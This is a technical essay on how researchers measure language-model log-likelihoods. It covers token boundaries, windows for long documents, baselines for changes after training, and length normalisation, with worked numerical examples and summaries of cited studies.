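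Over a longer text, the correction cancels except at the ends, because each word's numerator reappears as the next word's denominator. It therefore matters most for studies of single words, such as those that use a model's probabilities to predict how long people take to read each word. Pimentel and Meister reran two such analyses with the correction, one of reading times and one of word lengths. The measurements changed by small but statistically significant amounts, and the earlier conclusions stood. The corrected probabilities predicted reading times slightly better in their study but worse in one by Oh and Schuler, who suspect that the two studies' statistical models differed in their other predictors. Since nobody can yet predict in which direction the correction will change a result, a paper on word probabilities should state whether it used the correction.

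The researcher also has to define what counts as a word. If only spaces separate words, "ice" and "ice." are different words, and B should exclude the full stop. The first word of a text needs its own version of the formula because tokenisers usually don't put a space before it.

### Other splits of the same string

The score for a tokeniser's standard split is only a lower bound on the string's probability, because other token sequences spell the same characters. A string of n bytes has up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ splits if every piece is in the vocabulary. That makes 8 for " ice" and 262,144 for " a structural fault". The probability of the string is a sum:

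P(string) = Σ P(token sequence), over every sequence that spells the string

Pimentel and Meister point out that a perfect model would give the non-standard splits zero probability, because they never appear in the training data, but that a real model's softmax never outputs exactly zero. The omitted probability can be tiny. In the "processing" example, the unusual split was about one thirty-millionth as probable as the standard one, so adding it would not change any digit of the log-likelihood that a paper would print.

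Summing over splits matters more when the researcher has scored an unusual split by mistake, as in the trailing-space case, because the score then omits the standard split. It would also matter for a model trained with BPE dropout, which splits words at random during training so that the model learns several splits of each word. Biderman and colleagues mention BPE dropout as a possible future remedy for boundary problems.

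When a string ends partway through a token, finding the probability that a text continues with that string requires including tokens that run past its end. Xu and colleagues report that after " natural language", Llama 3.2 gives " processing" a probability of 0.788 and the token sequence for " processin" only 0.0000135. But every text that continues with " processing" also continues with " processin", so the probability that the text continues with " processin" is at least 0.788, about 58,000 times the probability of that token sequence.

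Even with correct boundaries, the number of tokens in the standard split affects the score. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) estimated how much being a single vocabulary entry instead of two raises a string's probability. Comparing common words with rare ones would not isolate this effect, because common words are both more predictable and more likely to be in the vocabulary.

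Researchers have used the way tokenisers are built to measure how being in the vocabulary affects a string's log-probability. A common algorithm, byte-pair encoding, adds strings to the vocabulary one at a time, in order of frequency, and stops at a size the developer chose, such as 32,000. The strings just before the cutoff are much like those just after it, but only the earlier ones become tokens. A jump in the model's log-probabilities at the cutoff therefore measures the effect of being in the vocabulary. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

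In a model with 57 million parameters, strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72 and those just outside had −10.60, a gap of 2.88 nats, or a factor of about 17 in probability. In a model with 850 million parameters, the gap was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7. The 17-fold figure is an average over strings near the cutoff in one small English model, so it is often worth quoting with that setting, and single strings may differ by more or less. The estimate was stable once the analysis included at least 1,000 strings on each side. The size of the effect in today's much bigger models is unknown, but it differed little between the models with 340 million and 850 million parameters, so it may not disappear as models grow.

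This matters when comparing the likelihood of one string across models with different tokenisers. In the bridge example, training raised the log-likelihood of " ice" by 1 nat in total. A second model whose tokeniser splits " ice" in two could score 1 nat lower for that reason alone. Comparing one model before and after training is safer because the split is the same both times. But the gap in the small model grew during most of its training, so some of it could remain in the before-and-after difference.

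### Special tokens and tokeniser versions

A model cannot score the first token of a text unless another token comes before it. Many tokenisers have a beginning-of-text token for this purpose. When the context is empty, lm-evaluation-harness puts this token or the end-of-text token before the continuation. If the continuation already starts with that token, the harness uses it as the context and doesn't score it.

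Whether to add a beginning-of-text token should depend on how the model was trained. In *TokEval*, a study of tokenisers, Meister (2026) scored pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. Every document in the models' training data had followed a beginning-of-text token, so Meister put one before each sentence and scored all the sentence's tokens. Without it, the first word would have gone unscored, and the comparison would have been incomplete for pairs that differed in that word. A model may also receive the token twice, if a chat template already contains it as text and the tokeniser adds its own.

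Some tokenisers add a space as well. In *Tokenization*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user found that encoding a text in pieces produced an extra token, number 29871, that did not appear when the text was encoded in one pass. Evaluation software may try to detect such behaviour. MosaicML's *Source code for composer.datasets.in_context_learning_evaluation* tokenises " a" and, if the result is one token, treats the tokeniser as one that needs a space before each continuation.

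The name of a tokeniser may not be enough to identify it. Meister trained one on English text that contained only 224 of the 256 possible byte values. The tokeniser deleted the other 32 from any text without warning, including the carriage return, an invisible line-ending character found in 3.2% of the sampled test documents of computer code. A model trained with this tokeniser scored 0.371 bits per byte on code (the text's negative log-likelihood in bits divided by its length in bytes, so lower is better). With the same configuration and all 256 byte values, the score was 0.399. The first model scored better partly because it never had to predict the deleted characters. Researchers can detect this fault by converting the token identifiers back into text and comparing the result with the original.

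### Truncated contexts

Every model has a maximum input length, and software has to shorten anything longer. MosaicML's code removes tokens from the start of the context. A prompt with solved examples usually starts with the instructions and the first example, so a "five-shot" test can lose its instructions and part of its first example.

The amount of context cut can also differ between answers. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and a prompt of 2,100, MosaicML's rule would cut 53 tokens of context when the model scores " ice" and 55 when it scores " a structural fault", because the longer answer takes up more room. A paper should give the limit and the number of items that exceeded it, since a reader cannot tell from the prompt template which items had their opening cut.

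### Long documents

To score a document longer than the model's limit, the researcher divides it into windows. Biderman and colleagues give the example of a 4,500-token document and a model with a limit of 2,048 tokens. With non-overlapping windows, the model scores tokens 1 to 2,048, then 2,049 to 4,096, then the remaining 404. The document's total log-likelihood is the sum of the log-likelihoods of the three windows.

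The drawback is that token 2,049 starts a new window, so the model predicts it from only one preceding token. Tokens with little context are harder to predict, which Press and colleagues named the early token curse. A model with a longer context limit needs fewer windows and so has fewer tokens with little context, which improves its score even if it predicts no better from the same context.

Overlapping windows reduce the problem. The researcher moves the window forward by a fixed number of tokens, the stride, and scores only the new tokens. With a limit of 2,048 and a stride of 512, every token after the first window has at least 1,537 tokens of context. This takes about four times as much computation as non-overlapping windows, unless the software can reuse earlier results.

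Suppose, for illustration, that each window after the first adds 20 nats to the document's total negative log-likelihood because the window's first tokens lack context. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the 4,500-token document has two such windows, which add 0.009 nats per token. With a limit of 256, it has 17, which add 0.076. A difference of 0.067 nats per token between two models could therefore come from the windows alone.

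Even "non-overlapping" can mean more than one thing. In Biderman and colleagues' description, the last 404 tokens get their own short window, so the first of them has one token of context. In the method described in the Harness's documentation, the last window is extended backwards to its full length and only the new tokens are scored, which gives that same token 1,645 tokens of context. The documentation also includes a warning that the Harness scores each document separately, while other software may join documents together, so that the end of one becomes context for the next.

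When software cuts a document short instead of dividing it, the researcher has to adjust the byte count used for bits per byte. Meister's rule is:

bytes counted = original bytes × (bytes in the decoded scored tokens / bytes in the whole decoded text)

Suppose a document has 10,000 bytes, the tokeniser drops 100 of them, and the model can score only 4,950 bytes' worth of tokens within the limit. The scored fraction is 4,950 / 9,900, or one half, so the document counts as 5,000 bytes. If the scored tokens have a total negative log-likelihood of 3,000 nats, or 4,328 bits, the result is 0.87 bits per byte. Dividing by the full 10,000 bytes would give 0.43 and make the model look twice as good, because the byte count would include text the model never scored.

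The rule starts from the original bytes because tokenisers can lose or alter characters. If each model's score used its own decoded text, two models with the same total negative log-likelihood could get different scores because their tokenisers had dropped different characters.

### What to disclose

For a short continuation, the required details fit in a table. This one covers GPT-2's score for " fine day." after "This is a".

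| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Tokeniser | GPT-2, with the library version and the revision of the tokeniser's files |
| Exact boundary | After the "a" and before the space |
| Context identifiers | 1212, 318, 257 |
| Scored identifiers | 3734, 1110, 13 |
| Method of splitting | Whole text tokenised together, no token healing |
| Special tokens | None added before the text, no end-of-text token scored |
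| Word-ending correction | None |
| Other splits of the string | Not summed |
| Input limit and truncation | 1,024 tokens, no items truncated |

The token identifiers give most of this information, so they belong in the stored record of each item. A reader can use them to check whether the space was a separate token, whether a special token came first and where scoring began, even if the paper's description is wrong.

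For long documents, the report should also give the window length, the stride, how the last window was handled, whether documents were scored separately, and how bytes were counted. An example is "windows of 2,048 tokens with a stride of 512, each document scored separately after one beginning-of-text token, and bytes counted from the original file".

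## The likelihood changed compared with what?

In the bridge example, training raised the log-likelihood of " ice" by 1.0 nat and that of " a structural fault" by 2.1 nats, both compared with the untrained model. With a different baseline, the same two models can yield a decrease for " ice". For example, its log-likelihood fell by 1.1 nats relative to that of " a structural fault".

The table gives five baselines. L₀ is a log-likelihood before training, L₁ is one after training, and L can be either.

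| Baseline | Formula | A: " ice" | B: " a structural fault" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model before training | L₁(answer given question) − L₀(answer given question) | +1.0 | +2.1 |
| Neutral prompt | L(answer given question) − L(answer given neutral prompt) | 2.0 before, 1.5 after | 3.6 before, 5.3 after |
| Competing answer | L(answer given question) − L(other answer given question) | 5.4 before, 4.3 after | −5.4 before, −4.3 after |
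| Control items | (L₁ − L₀ for the answer) − (average L₁ − L₀ for the controls) | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| Chance | L(answer given question) + number of tokens × ln(vocabulary size) | 7.8 before, 8.8 after | 24.1 before, 26.2 after |

The neutral prompt is "Answer:". With this prompt, A scores −5.0 before training and −3.5 after, while B scores −12.0 before and −11.6 after. The control items are answers to questions on unrelated topics. Suppose one-token answers gained 0.6 nats on average and three-token answers gained 0.9. Chance is a uniform guess over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

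Three of the baselines (neutral prompt, competing answer and chance) describe one model at a time, so measuring a change takes a second subtraction. The result is a difference of differences:

change = [L₁(target) − L₁(reference)] − [L₀(target) − L₀(reference)]

The change in a relative score equals the target's gain minus the reference's gain. Relative to the neutral prompt "Answer:", A's gain of 1.0 nats becomes a loss of 0.5, because " ice" gained 1.5 nats after that prompt. B's gain of 2.1 becomes 1.7. A's lead over B shrinks from 5.4 to 4.3. Chance is the same before and after training, so subtracting it leaves the original gains of 1.0 and 2.1.

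### The model before the intervention

Subtracting an item's score before training from its score after training removes the effect of whatever stayed constant, such as how common the item's words are. But the subtraction cannot show which part of the training caused the change, because any feature of it, such as the topic, the format or the number of steps, could have done so.

A better baseline for that purpose is a model trained the same way but without the item. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines memorisation of a text as the difference in average performance on that text between models trained with it and models trained without it. Estimating this usually takes many models, but Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use two in *TRAP*. They split a dataset at random and train one model on each half with the same recipe. On texts from the first half,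 they then subtract the second model's log-likelihood from the first's, so that patterns appearing in both halves cancel out.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues argue that most measures of memorisation compare a model's likelihood with that of a reference, and differ in which reference they use. If the reference is a uniform guess, everything the model has learned counts as memorisation. If it is a general language model, ordinary grammar no longer counts, but skill at the task still does. In one of their experiments, they trained models to give job applicants' portal numbers, which were computed from details in each applicant's file using an unstated rule. The models learned the rule when it was easy and memorised almost nothing, but when it was too hard, they associated each number with the applicant's name and ID instead. Training would make the correct numbers more likely in both cases, so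 the untrained model alone is a poor baseline for distinguishing memorisation from learning the rule.

Unlearning research, which tries to remove particular information from a model, needs the same kind of baseline. A fall in an answer's likelihood does not show that the model now resembles one that never saw the answer. TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, allows that comparison because researchers can train a model on only the data it should keep. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) describes the usual procedure:

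1. For each question, divide the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrase of the right one, with each probability adjusted for length.
2. Collect these ratios for the unlearned model and for the model that never saw the data.
3. Compare the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which asks whether two samples could come from the same distribution.
4. Report the base-ten logarithm of the p-value as "forget quality". Values near zero mean that the test found little difference.

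The paper found that the result depends strongly on whether researchers score the original answer or a paraphrase. The number of questions also matters, because a small test can miss a real difference and make unlearning look successful. Often there is no baseline model trained without the unwanted data. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) had one for only one of its two benchmarks, and used forget quality only to choose settings.

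### A neutral prompt

The difference between an answer's log-likelihood after a question and after a neutral prompt is called pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI = log P(answer given question) − log P(answer given neutral prompt)

Dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after "Answer:" shows how much the question itself raises that probability. For the bridge question, this ratio fell from 7.4 before training to 4.5 afterwards for " ice", which training made a more likely answer in general. For " a structural fault", the ratio rose from 37 to 200, so most of its gain in probability depends on the question.

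PMI can therefore rule out the explanation that an answer became equally more likely everywhere. It cannot show that the model responds to the question's meaning, because "The road was closed because of" might raise the probability of " ice" just as much. A fall in PMI also does not mean that users will see the answer less often, since more replies to the bridge question begin with " ice" after training than before.

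Strictly, the second term should be the answer's probability averaged over all the prompts of interest. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, instead use the answer's probability given an empty prompt. They compared this with an average over shuffled prompts on 26 models and found positive correlations. This supports using the empty prompt to compare models, but correlated measures can still give different values.

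Their results also include real cases in which the two measures disagree. In one, they compared a Llama 3.1 model before and after training on preference data (which mark one reply as better than another) from the Tulu 3 collection. On Tulu 3 replies, the average log-likelihood fell by 24.0 while the average PMI rose by 2.4. The replies' average log-likelihood without their prompts must therefore have fallen further, by 26.4.

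Oyama and colleagues list four such before-and-after pairs. In all four, PMI rose on text from the collection used in training and fell on text from another collection. Raw log-likelihood broke that pattern twice. Four pairs is a small sample, and one PMI rise was only 0.4, but the pattern suggests that PMI can reveal effects of training data that raw log-likelihood obscures.

Biderman and colleagues list three options for the neutral prompt: an empty string, a beginning-of-text token, or a placeholder such as "Answer:". The Language Model Evaluation Harness offers PMI scoring as acc_mutual_info, but that name does not identify which prompt a study used. Reporting an empty string is also ambiguous, because software may replace it with either a beginning-of-text or an end-of-text token.

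The options can also give opposite results. Documents rarely begin with a space and a lower-case "ice", so " ice" is likely to score much lower after a beginning-of-text token than after "Answer:". Suppose it scores −9.0 after the beginning-of-text token before training and −8.8 afterwards, because the training texts were all questions and answers and had little effect on the model's predictions of how documents begin. PMI then rises by 0.8 nats, from 6.0 to 6.8, whereas it falls by 0.5 nats when the neutral prompt is "Answer:".

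### A competing answer

Comparing the likelihoods of two answers to the same question removes any change that affects both equally, such as a greater tendency to give short replies. However, it doesn't show how each answer's likelihood changed. A's lead over B shrank by 1.1 nats even though A became more likely, because B's likelihood rose by more.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, use this baseline to define what a model believes:

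belief = log P(true answer given question) − log P(false answer given question)

A positive value means the model assigns a higher likelihood to the true answer than to the false one. The researchers continued training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 facts, such as which animal runs fastest. They varied the share of texts that gave a false answer, such as "tiger" instead of "cheetah".

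When 10% of the texts were false, the models wrote the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the texts were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the average gap between the first tokens of the true and false answers was +3 to +4 in the late layers with 10% false texts, and −7.3 in the last layer with only false texts.

The gap compares only two candidate answers, so it assigns a belief even when the model's written reply matches neither. This was typically the case for 25% to 35% of replies. Recording the written replies as well, as Churina and colleagues did, shows how often this happens.

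Their study also shows why researchers should specify exactly which model "before" refers to. For the layer-by-layer comparison, the earliest model was a checkpoint (a saved copy) taken between 100 and 1,200 steps into the new training. When the training used only false texts, preferences visibly shifted after about 1,000 steps, so a checkpoint near the end of that range could already include some of the shift.

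Some questions have no natural incorrect option to compare with the correct one. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) tests whether a model assigns a word a higher likelihood after the word has appeared earlier in the session. One experiment uses the gap between a correct and an incorrect option. In another, any word can fill the blank, so the paper uses the word's raw log-likelihood and subtracts the value from the word's first appearance. To check this baseline, the researchers also scored each sentence in isolation. The average difference was below 0.05, so earlier material in the session probably did not distort the baseline.

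### Control items

Control items are questions or texts that the intervention should not affect. If their likelihoods also rise, part of the target's rise is probably a general effect of training. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, give the conditions under which subtracting the controls' change isolates the effect of training on particular texts. For texts that a model trains on at step g, and a later checkpoint c, their estimate is:

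effect = [average L at c − average L at g − 1, trained texts] − [average L at c − average L at g − 1, untrained texts]

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that if the model had not trained on the trained texts, their likelihood would have changed as much, on average, as that of the untrained texts. It also assumes no anticipation, meaning that training on a text has no effect before it happens. The two groups can start with different average likelihoods, which is useful because developers may remove duplicates from the training data but not from the held-out texts. The estimate applies to a group of texts and cannot be used to measure how much the model memorised any one of them.

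Parallel trends could easily fail in the bridge example if every control had one token. A three-token answer has more scores that can change, so B needs controls of the same length.

Controls also fail if the intervention affects them. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 unusual texts, one per experiment. Each text contained one of 12 keywords; one text, for example, associates joy with the colour vermilion. They then divided the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, both in the original text and after other openings such as "The color of the sand typically is".

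Training made "vermilion" more likely as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. It also made the word more likely after openings about unrelated themes, such as countries or jobs, but by much less. Subtracting the change on other colour sentences would therefore hide much of the effect of training, and subtracting the change on unrelated sentences would hide a little of it.

Sun and colleagues tested all 110 texts for each keyword on the same openings, so the ratios for those texts have the same starting probabilities in the denominator. If one text spreads the keyword more than another, the difference cannot be due to a lower starting probability.

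*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found the same distinction after a single training step on one pair of replies. The preferred reply and others similar in meaning became more likely, the rejected reply became less likely, and the likelihood of unrelated replies barely changed.

A paper can use several sets of controls, some more closely related to the target than others. *Confess What You Know* (2026) follows TOFU's protocol, which scores a model on questions it should forget, then on questions about other invented people, real authors and general facts. Likelihoods should fall on the first set and stay high on the other three. A paper should list what is in each set, because an average over controls depends on which questions they contain. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* warns that its measure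 of retained ability is not comparable between benchmarks for this reason.

A control run applies the same idea to the whole training procedure. Churina and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the usual schedule but without false texts, then compared scores on the HellaSwag test.

| 3-billion-parameter model | Fall in HellaSwag accuracy from 0.529 |
|---|---|
| Four runs with false texts, average over checkpoints | 0.12 to 0.16 |
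| Same four runs, lowest checkpoint | 0.17 to 0.18 |
| Control run, later checkpoints | 0.15 to 0.17 |

The paper calls the control's decline modest and attributes the loss of accuracy to the false texts. But subtracting the control's decline from this model's loss leaves almost nothing. Still, the control declined gradually, so the false texts may have made the loss happen sooner. The 7-billion-parameter model lost more, 0.21 to 0.27 on average, but the control run used a model of a different size.

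The 7-billion-parameter model also improved on a logic test, from 0.472 to between 0.73 and 0.81. The smaller control showed no consistent improvement, which the paper takes as evidence that false texts caused the gain. But the smaller models trained on false texts did not improve either, so the control is weak evidence about what caused the larger model's gain.

### Chance

Chance is the score that guessing would produce. For a choice among k options it is 1/k, and for a token it is one divided by the vocabulary size. A score clearly above chance, given the number of items, rules out lucky guessing but not a fixed bias, such as favouring one option. Chance is also constant, so it cannot explain why a score changed.

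Chance is a more informative baseline when it is calculated over a narrower set of options. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used it this way, along with several other baselines, in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They trained ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events. They trained each version of a model on reactions written from one of six beliefs about oneself: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these.

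The test described 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one per belief. The researchers counted the reply with the highest average log-likelihood per token as the model's choice. Their main measure, the shift, is the share of items on which the model chose the trained belief's reply after training, minus the same share before training. They calculated it on 60 items that asked for something other than an immediate reaction, such as an explanation of why an event happened.

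| Baseline | Result |
|---|---|
| Same model before training | Share rose from 16.7% to between 31% and 41%, a shift of 14.4 to 23.9 points |
| Same model trained on neutral replies (three models) | Belief-trained version chose its belief more often in every comparison |
| Chance among the three negative or three positive beliefs, 33.3% | Trained belief made up 46.4% to 51.9% of choices |
| Same replies after "Say something." (Llama-3.1-8B) | Shift fell from about 22 points to 6.1 |
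| Accuracy on factual questions, as a control (three models) | Negative and positive beliefs differed by at most 2.5 points in two models, but negative beliefs scored 1.5 to 5.5 points lower in the third |

The neutral-training baseline matters most for single beliefs. Neutral training alone raised the share of items on which the models chose "worthy" replies by 13.9 to 24.4 percentage points, and training on the "worthy" belief added another 5.0 to 16.7. In a comparison with the untrained model alone, both increases would have looked like effects of training on the belief. This problem doesn't show up in the average over all six beliefs, because the model chooses exactly one reply per item, so gains under neutral training cancel against losses elsewhere.

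Given the 33.3% baseline, training probably didn't just raise the likelihood of all negative or all positive replies. Models trained on "unlovable" were an exception, shifting more towards "worthless" (13.7 points) than towards "unlovable" (9.5 points).

The result after subtracting the "Say something." baseline is harder to interpret. The trained belief's share among beliefs of the same tone was 35.9%, close to chance, so most of the shift did not depend on the situation in the question. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model acquired a belief that holds across situations. A general preference for certain phrases could produce the same pattern, although only 1.7% of the test replies shared a five-word sequence with the training texts. In a study of a model's general character, a change that appears after any prompt may be the effect of interest, and subtracting it would remove the finding.

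### Levels as well as differences

Wu and colleagues also report that models trained to be "incapable" chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained to be "capable", on questions that both could answer correctly. The same ratio could result from the "incapable" training raising the rate or from the "capable" training lowering it. Readers can tell which happened only if they have the rate for each model, including the untrained one.

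A more serious example comes from direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared log-likelihoods on test data before and after this training and found that both kinds of reply had become much less likely. The gap in log-likelihood can therefore grow even when the chosen reply becomes less likely, if the rejected reply's log-likelihood falls further.

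In the bridge example, A's lead over B would also shrink from 5.4 to 4.3 if A fell to −20.0 and B to −24.3, and then the model would almost never write either answer. Publishing the levels removes the ambiguity and takes little space:

| Log-likelihood | Question, before | Question, after | "Answer:", before | "Answer:", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: " ice" | −3.0 | −2.0 | −5.0 | −3.5 |
| B: " a structural fault" | −8.4 | −6.3 | −12.0 | −11.6 |

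A reader can use these eight numbers to calculate the change relative to the untrained model, the neutral prompt or the competing answer. Comparing with controls also requires the control items' scores before and after training, and comparing with chance requires the vocabulary size and the number of tokens in each answer.

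## How were scores adjusted for length and combined across items?

Each extra token can only lower an answer's log-likelihood, so longer answers tend to score lower. To compensate, researchers often divide each answer's log-likelihood by its length. This step, length normalisation, can change which answer counts as the model's choice. The bridge example gives a different pattern under each of three common rules:

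| Score | A: " ice", before → after | B: " a structural fault", before → after | Higher before | Higher after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, no normalisation | −3.0 → −2.0 | −8.4 → −6.3 | A | A |
| Divided by tokens (1 and 3) | −3.0 → −2.0 | −2.8 → −2.1 | B | A |
| Divided by bytes (4 and 19) | −0.75 → −0.50 | −0.44 → −0.33 | B | B |

Dividing by characters gives the same numbers as dividing by bytes here, because each character in these answers takes up one byte.

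The rule also affects which answer appears to have gained more from training. B's total rose by 2.1 nats and A's by 1.0, but A gained 1.0 nats per token and B only 0.7.

Ranking options by summed log-likelihood needs no assumption about length if the goal is to find which exact text the model is more likely to write. Using the sum to test knowledge assumes that the options' lengths don't matter, which is hard to defend when one option is a word and another is a sentence. Dividing by the number of tokens assumes that an answer with twice as many tokens as an equally good one should have twice as negative a log-likelihood. Dividing by characters or bytes makes the same assumption about the number of characters or bytes.

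Researchers disagree about whether tokens are a suitable unit of length. EleutherAI, the research group that develops the Language Model Evaluation Harness, explains in a blog post that the Harness does not report per-token scores because they depend on the tokeniser. Two models could give every string the same log-likelihood and still get different per-token scores if their tokenisers split the strings differently. Gu and colleagues reply that normalisation only has to rank the answers within one model, where the tokeniser is fixed.

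That reply works for a single model, but not for comparing accuracy between models. Suppose a second model gave both bridge answers the same log-likelihoods as the untrained model, but split " ice" into two tokens. A's per-token score would be −1.5 instead of −3.0, so the second model would choose A where the first chose B, and only one of them would be marked correct.

On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, dividing an answer's log-probability by its number of characters can make the less likely answer win. Suppose a model gives " no" a probability of 54% and " yes" 46%. Counting the opening space, " no" has three characters and " yes" has four, so " no" scores −0.205 and " yes" wins with −0.194. Gu and colleagues use no normalisation on BoolQ for this reason, even though dividing by characters gave some models a slightly higher score.

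### What acc_norm divides by

The Harness reports a length-normalised accuracy called acc_norm, and published descriptions disagree about its unit. According to Biderman and colleagues, EleutherAI's post and *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, it divides by bytes, but Gu and colleagues write that it divides by characters. In the code in lm-evaluation-harness' *Metrics*, the software's documentation page for its scores, acc_norm divides by characters, and a separate score called acc_bytes divides by bytes.

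Character and byte counts are the same for plain English text. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, an accented letter such as the "é" in Italian "perché" takes two bytes, and most Chinese characters take three. The difference can matter when the options mix scripts. Suppose a model gives "5 km" a log-likelihood of −3.0 and 五公里, "five kilometres", −4.5. "5 km" scores higher per character (−0.75 against −1.5), but 五公里 scores higher per byte (−0.5 against −0.75). When all the options are in one script, the two counts are nearly proportional, so the choice of divisor seldom changes which option scores highest.

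A paper also has to state whether the length includes the opening space. Gu and colleagues include it, while the documentation's description of acc_norm doesn't mention it. Counting the space lengthens " ice" by a third but " a structural fault" by only an eighteenth, which favors short answers. Suppose a third answer to the bridge question, " flooding", had a log-likelihood of −4.8 after training. After dividing by length, " ice" would win if the space is counted (−0.50 against −0.53), but " flooding" would win if it isn't (−0.60 against −0.67).

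### Which scheme gave the highest accuracy

In 2024, Gu and colleagues compared four scoring schemes: no normalisation, division by the number of tokens, division by the number of characters, and pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the neutral prompt "Answer:". They tested 15 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them instruction-tuned, on ten multiple-choice tests in cloze format and recorded which scheme gave each model its highest accuracy.

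| Test | Models for which dividing by characters was best, of 15 | Scheme that Gu and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 15 | Characters |
| ARC-Easy | 13 | Characters |
| Social IQa | 13 | Characters |
| MMLU | 7 | Characters |
| PIQA | 7 | Characters |
| BoolQ | 7 | None |
| ARC-Challenge | 5 | PMI |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | PMI |
| OpenBookQA | 0 | PMI |
| WinoGrande | 0 | None |

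PMI was best for all 15 models on OpenBookQA and for 10 on ARC-Challenge. It was also best for 8 of the 15 on MMLU, but Gu and colleagues recommend normalizing by character count there because PMI takes extra computation. On WinoGrande the choice of normalization makes no difference, since the scored text is identical for both options and only the prompt varies.

On average, the recommended scheme came within 1.1 points of each model's best scheme on every test. This supports the recommendations, but a poor choice of scheme can still lower scores a lot. Holtzman and colleagues, for example, gained 25 points on OpenBookQA by switching to PMI.

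Choosing the scheme that gives the highest accuracy is also questionable. If the correct answers in a test are longer than the wrong ones, a scheme biased towards long answers will raise accuracy without measuring knowledge any better. Gu and colleagues describe the advantage of dividing by characters on BoolQ as an accident of spelling, but the same problem could be affecting other tests less visibly.

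### Why division can over-correct

Division removes the effect of length only if log-likelihood falls in proportion to length. In practice, the start of an answer is often hard to predict and the rest easier, because the first words narrow down what can follow. Suppose a typical answer of n tokens costs 3 nats for getting started and 1 nat per token:

L = −(3 + n)

L / n = −(1 + 3/n)

A one-token answer then has a sum and an average of −4, while a five-token answer has a sum of −8 and an average of −1.6. Both answers are typical for their length, but the short one has the higher sum and the long one has the higher average.

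Averaging over tokens also raises the score of an option with predictable padding. After training, A beats B with an average of −2.0 per token to B's −2.1. If B ended in a full stop and A did not, and the model gave that full stop a log-probability of −0.3, B's average would rise to −1.65 and B would win, even though adding the full stop makes the string less likely.

On real test data, dividing log-likelihood by answer length doesn't make length irrelevant. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025), a study of commonsense tests, plotted log-likelihood against answer length in bytes and found a visible correlation for both the total and the total divided by bytes. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) found that length normalisation frequently over-corrects, replacing a bias towards short answers with a bias towards long ones.

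Some researchers try to correct by less, dividing by the length raised to a power α:

score = L / n^α

With α = 0 this is the plain sum, and with α = 1 it is the average per token. In the bridge example before training, A wins when α is below about 0.94 and B wins when it is above. *LBR* (2026) studied this formula in language models that recommend products by writing their titles. Normalisation could bias recommendations towards items with long titles, and it could lower accuracy even with α close to 0. Accuracy was often best with α near 0, but a substantial bias towards short titles then remained. The paper attributes this to some tokens being easier to predict than others, because the model can only write titles that exist in the catalogue, which leaves many possible tokens at some positions and only a few at others.

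*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text. Length normalisation and PMI both raised accuracy when the correct option was shorter and lowered it when the correct option was longer. The average gains were small or negative. The direction is surprising for length normalisation, because dividing a negative score by a greater length normally helps the longer option. Readers would need the value of α, including its sign, to explain this.

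### A prior over length

Oostermeijer proposes a different correction, Bayesian accuracy, which starts from an explicit prior over answer length, meaning how probable each length is before the wording is considered. It combines this prior with the model's likelihood to compute each candidate's posterior probability, then takes the candidate with the highest posterior as the model's answer.

A simple version follows from Bayes' theorem. Write n(a) for the length of answer a in tokens and π(n) for the prior probability of length n. For any given length, the probabilities of all possible token sequences of that length add up to one (as long as nobody scores an end token). The ordinary likelihood can therefore serve as the probability of the answer given its length, and

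P(a | question, candidates) = π(n(a)) × P(a | question) / Σ π(n(b)) × P(b | question)

where the sum runs over all the candidates b. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it cannot affect the ranking. Taking logarithms of the numerator leaves

score(a) = L(a) + ln π(n(a))

If log-likelihoods typically fall by c nats per token, a prior proportional to e^(cn) cancels the decline, and the score becomes L + cn. The typical answers above have a log-likelihood of −3 − n, so setting c = 1 gives a score of −3 at every length. Dividing by n left the scores dependent on length because it spread the fixed 3 nats over more tokens in longer answers.

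The result now depends on c, as the bridge example shows:

| c, in nats per token | A, before → after | B, before → after | Higher before | Higher after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | −1.0 → 0.0 | −2.4 → −0.3 | A | A |
| 2.5 | −0.5 → 0.5 | −0.9 → 1.2 | A | B |
| 3.0 | 0.0 → 1.0 | 0.6 → 2.7 | B | B |

With c = 2.5, training switches the model's choice from A to B. With per-token scoring, the same log-likelihoods give a switch from B to A. A paper that uses a length prior therefore has to report the prior and how the researchers chose it.

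In studies of training, adding a length term to scores has an advantage over dividing them by length, because the term is the same before and after training. A's gain therefore stays at 1.0 nats and B's at 2.1 for any value of c.

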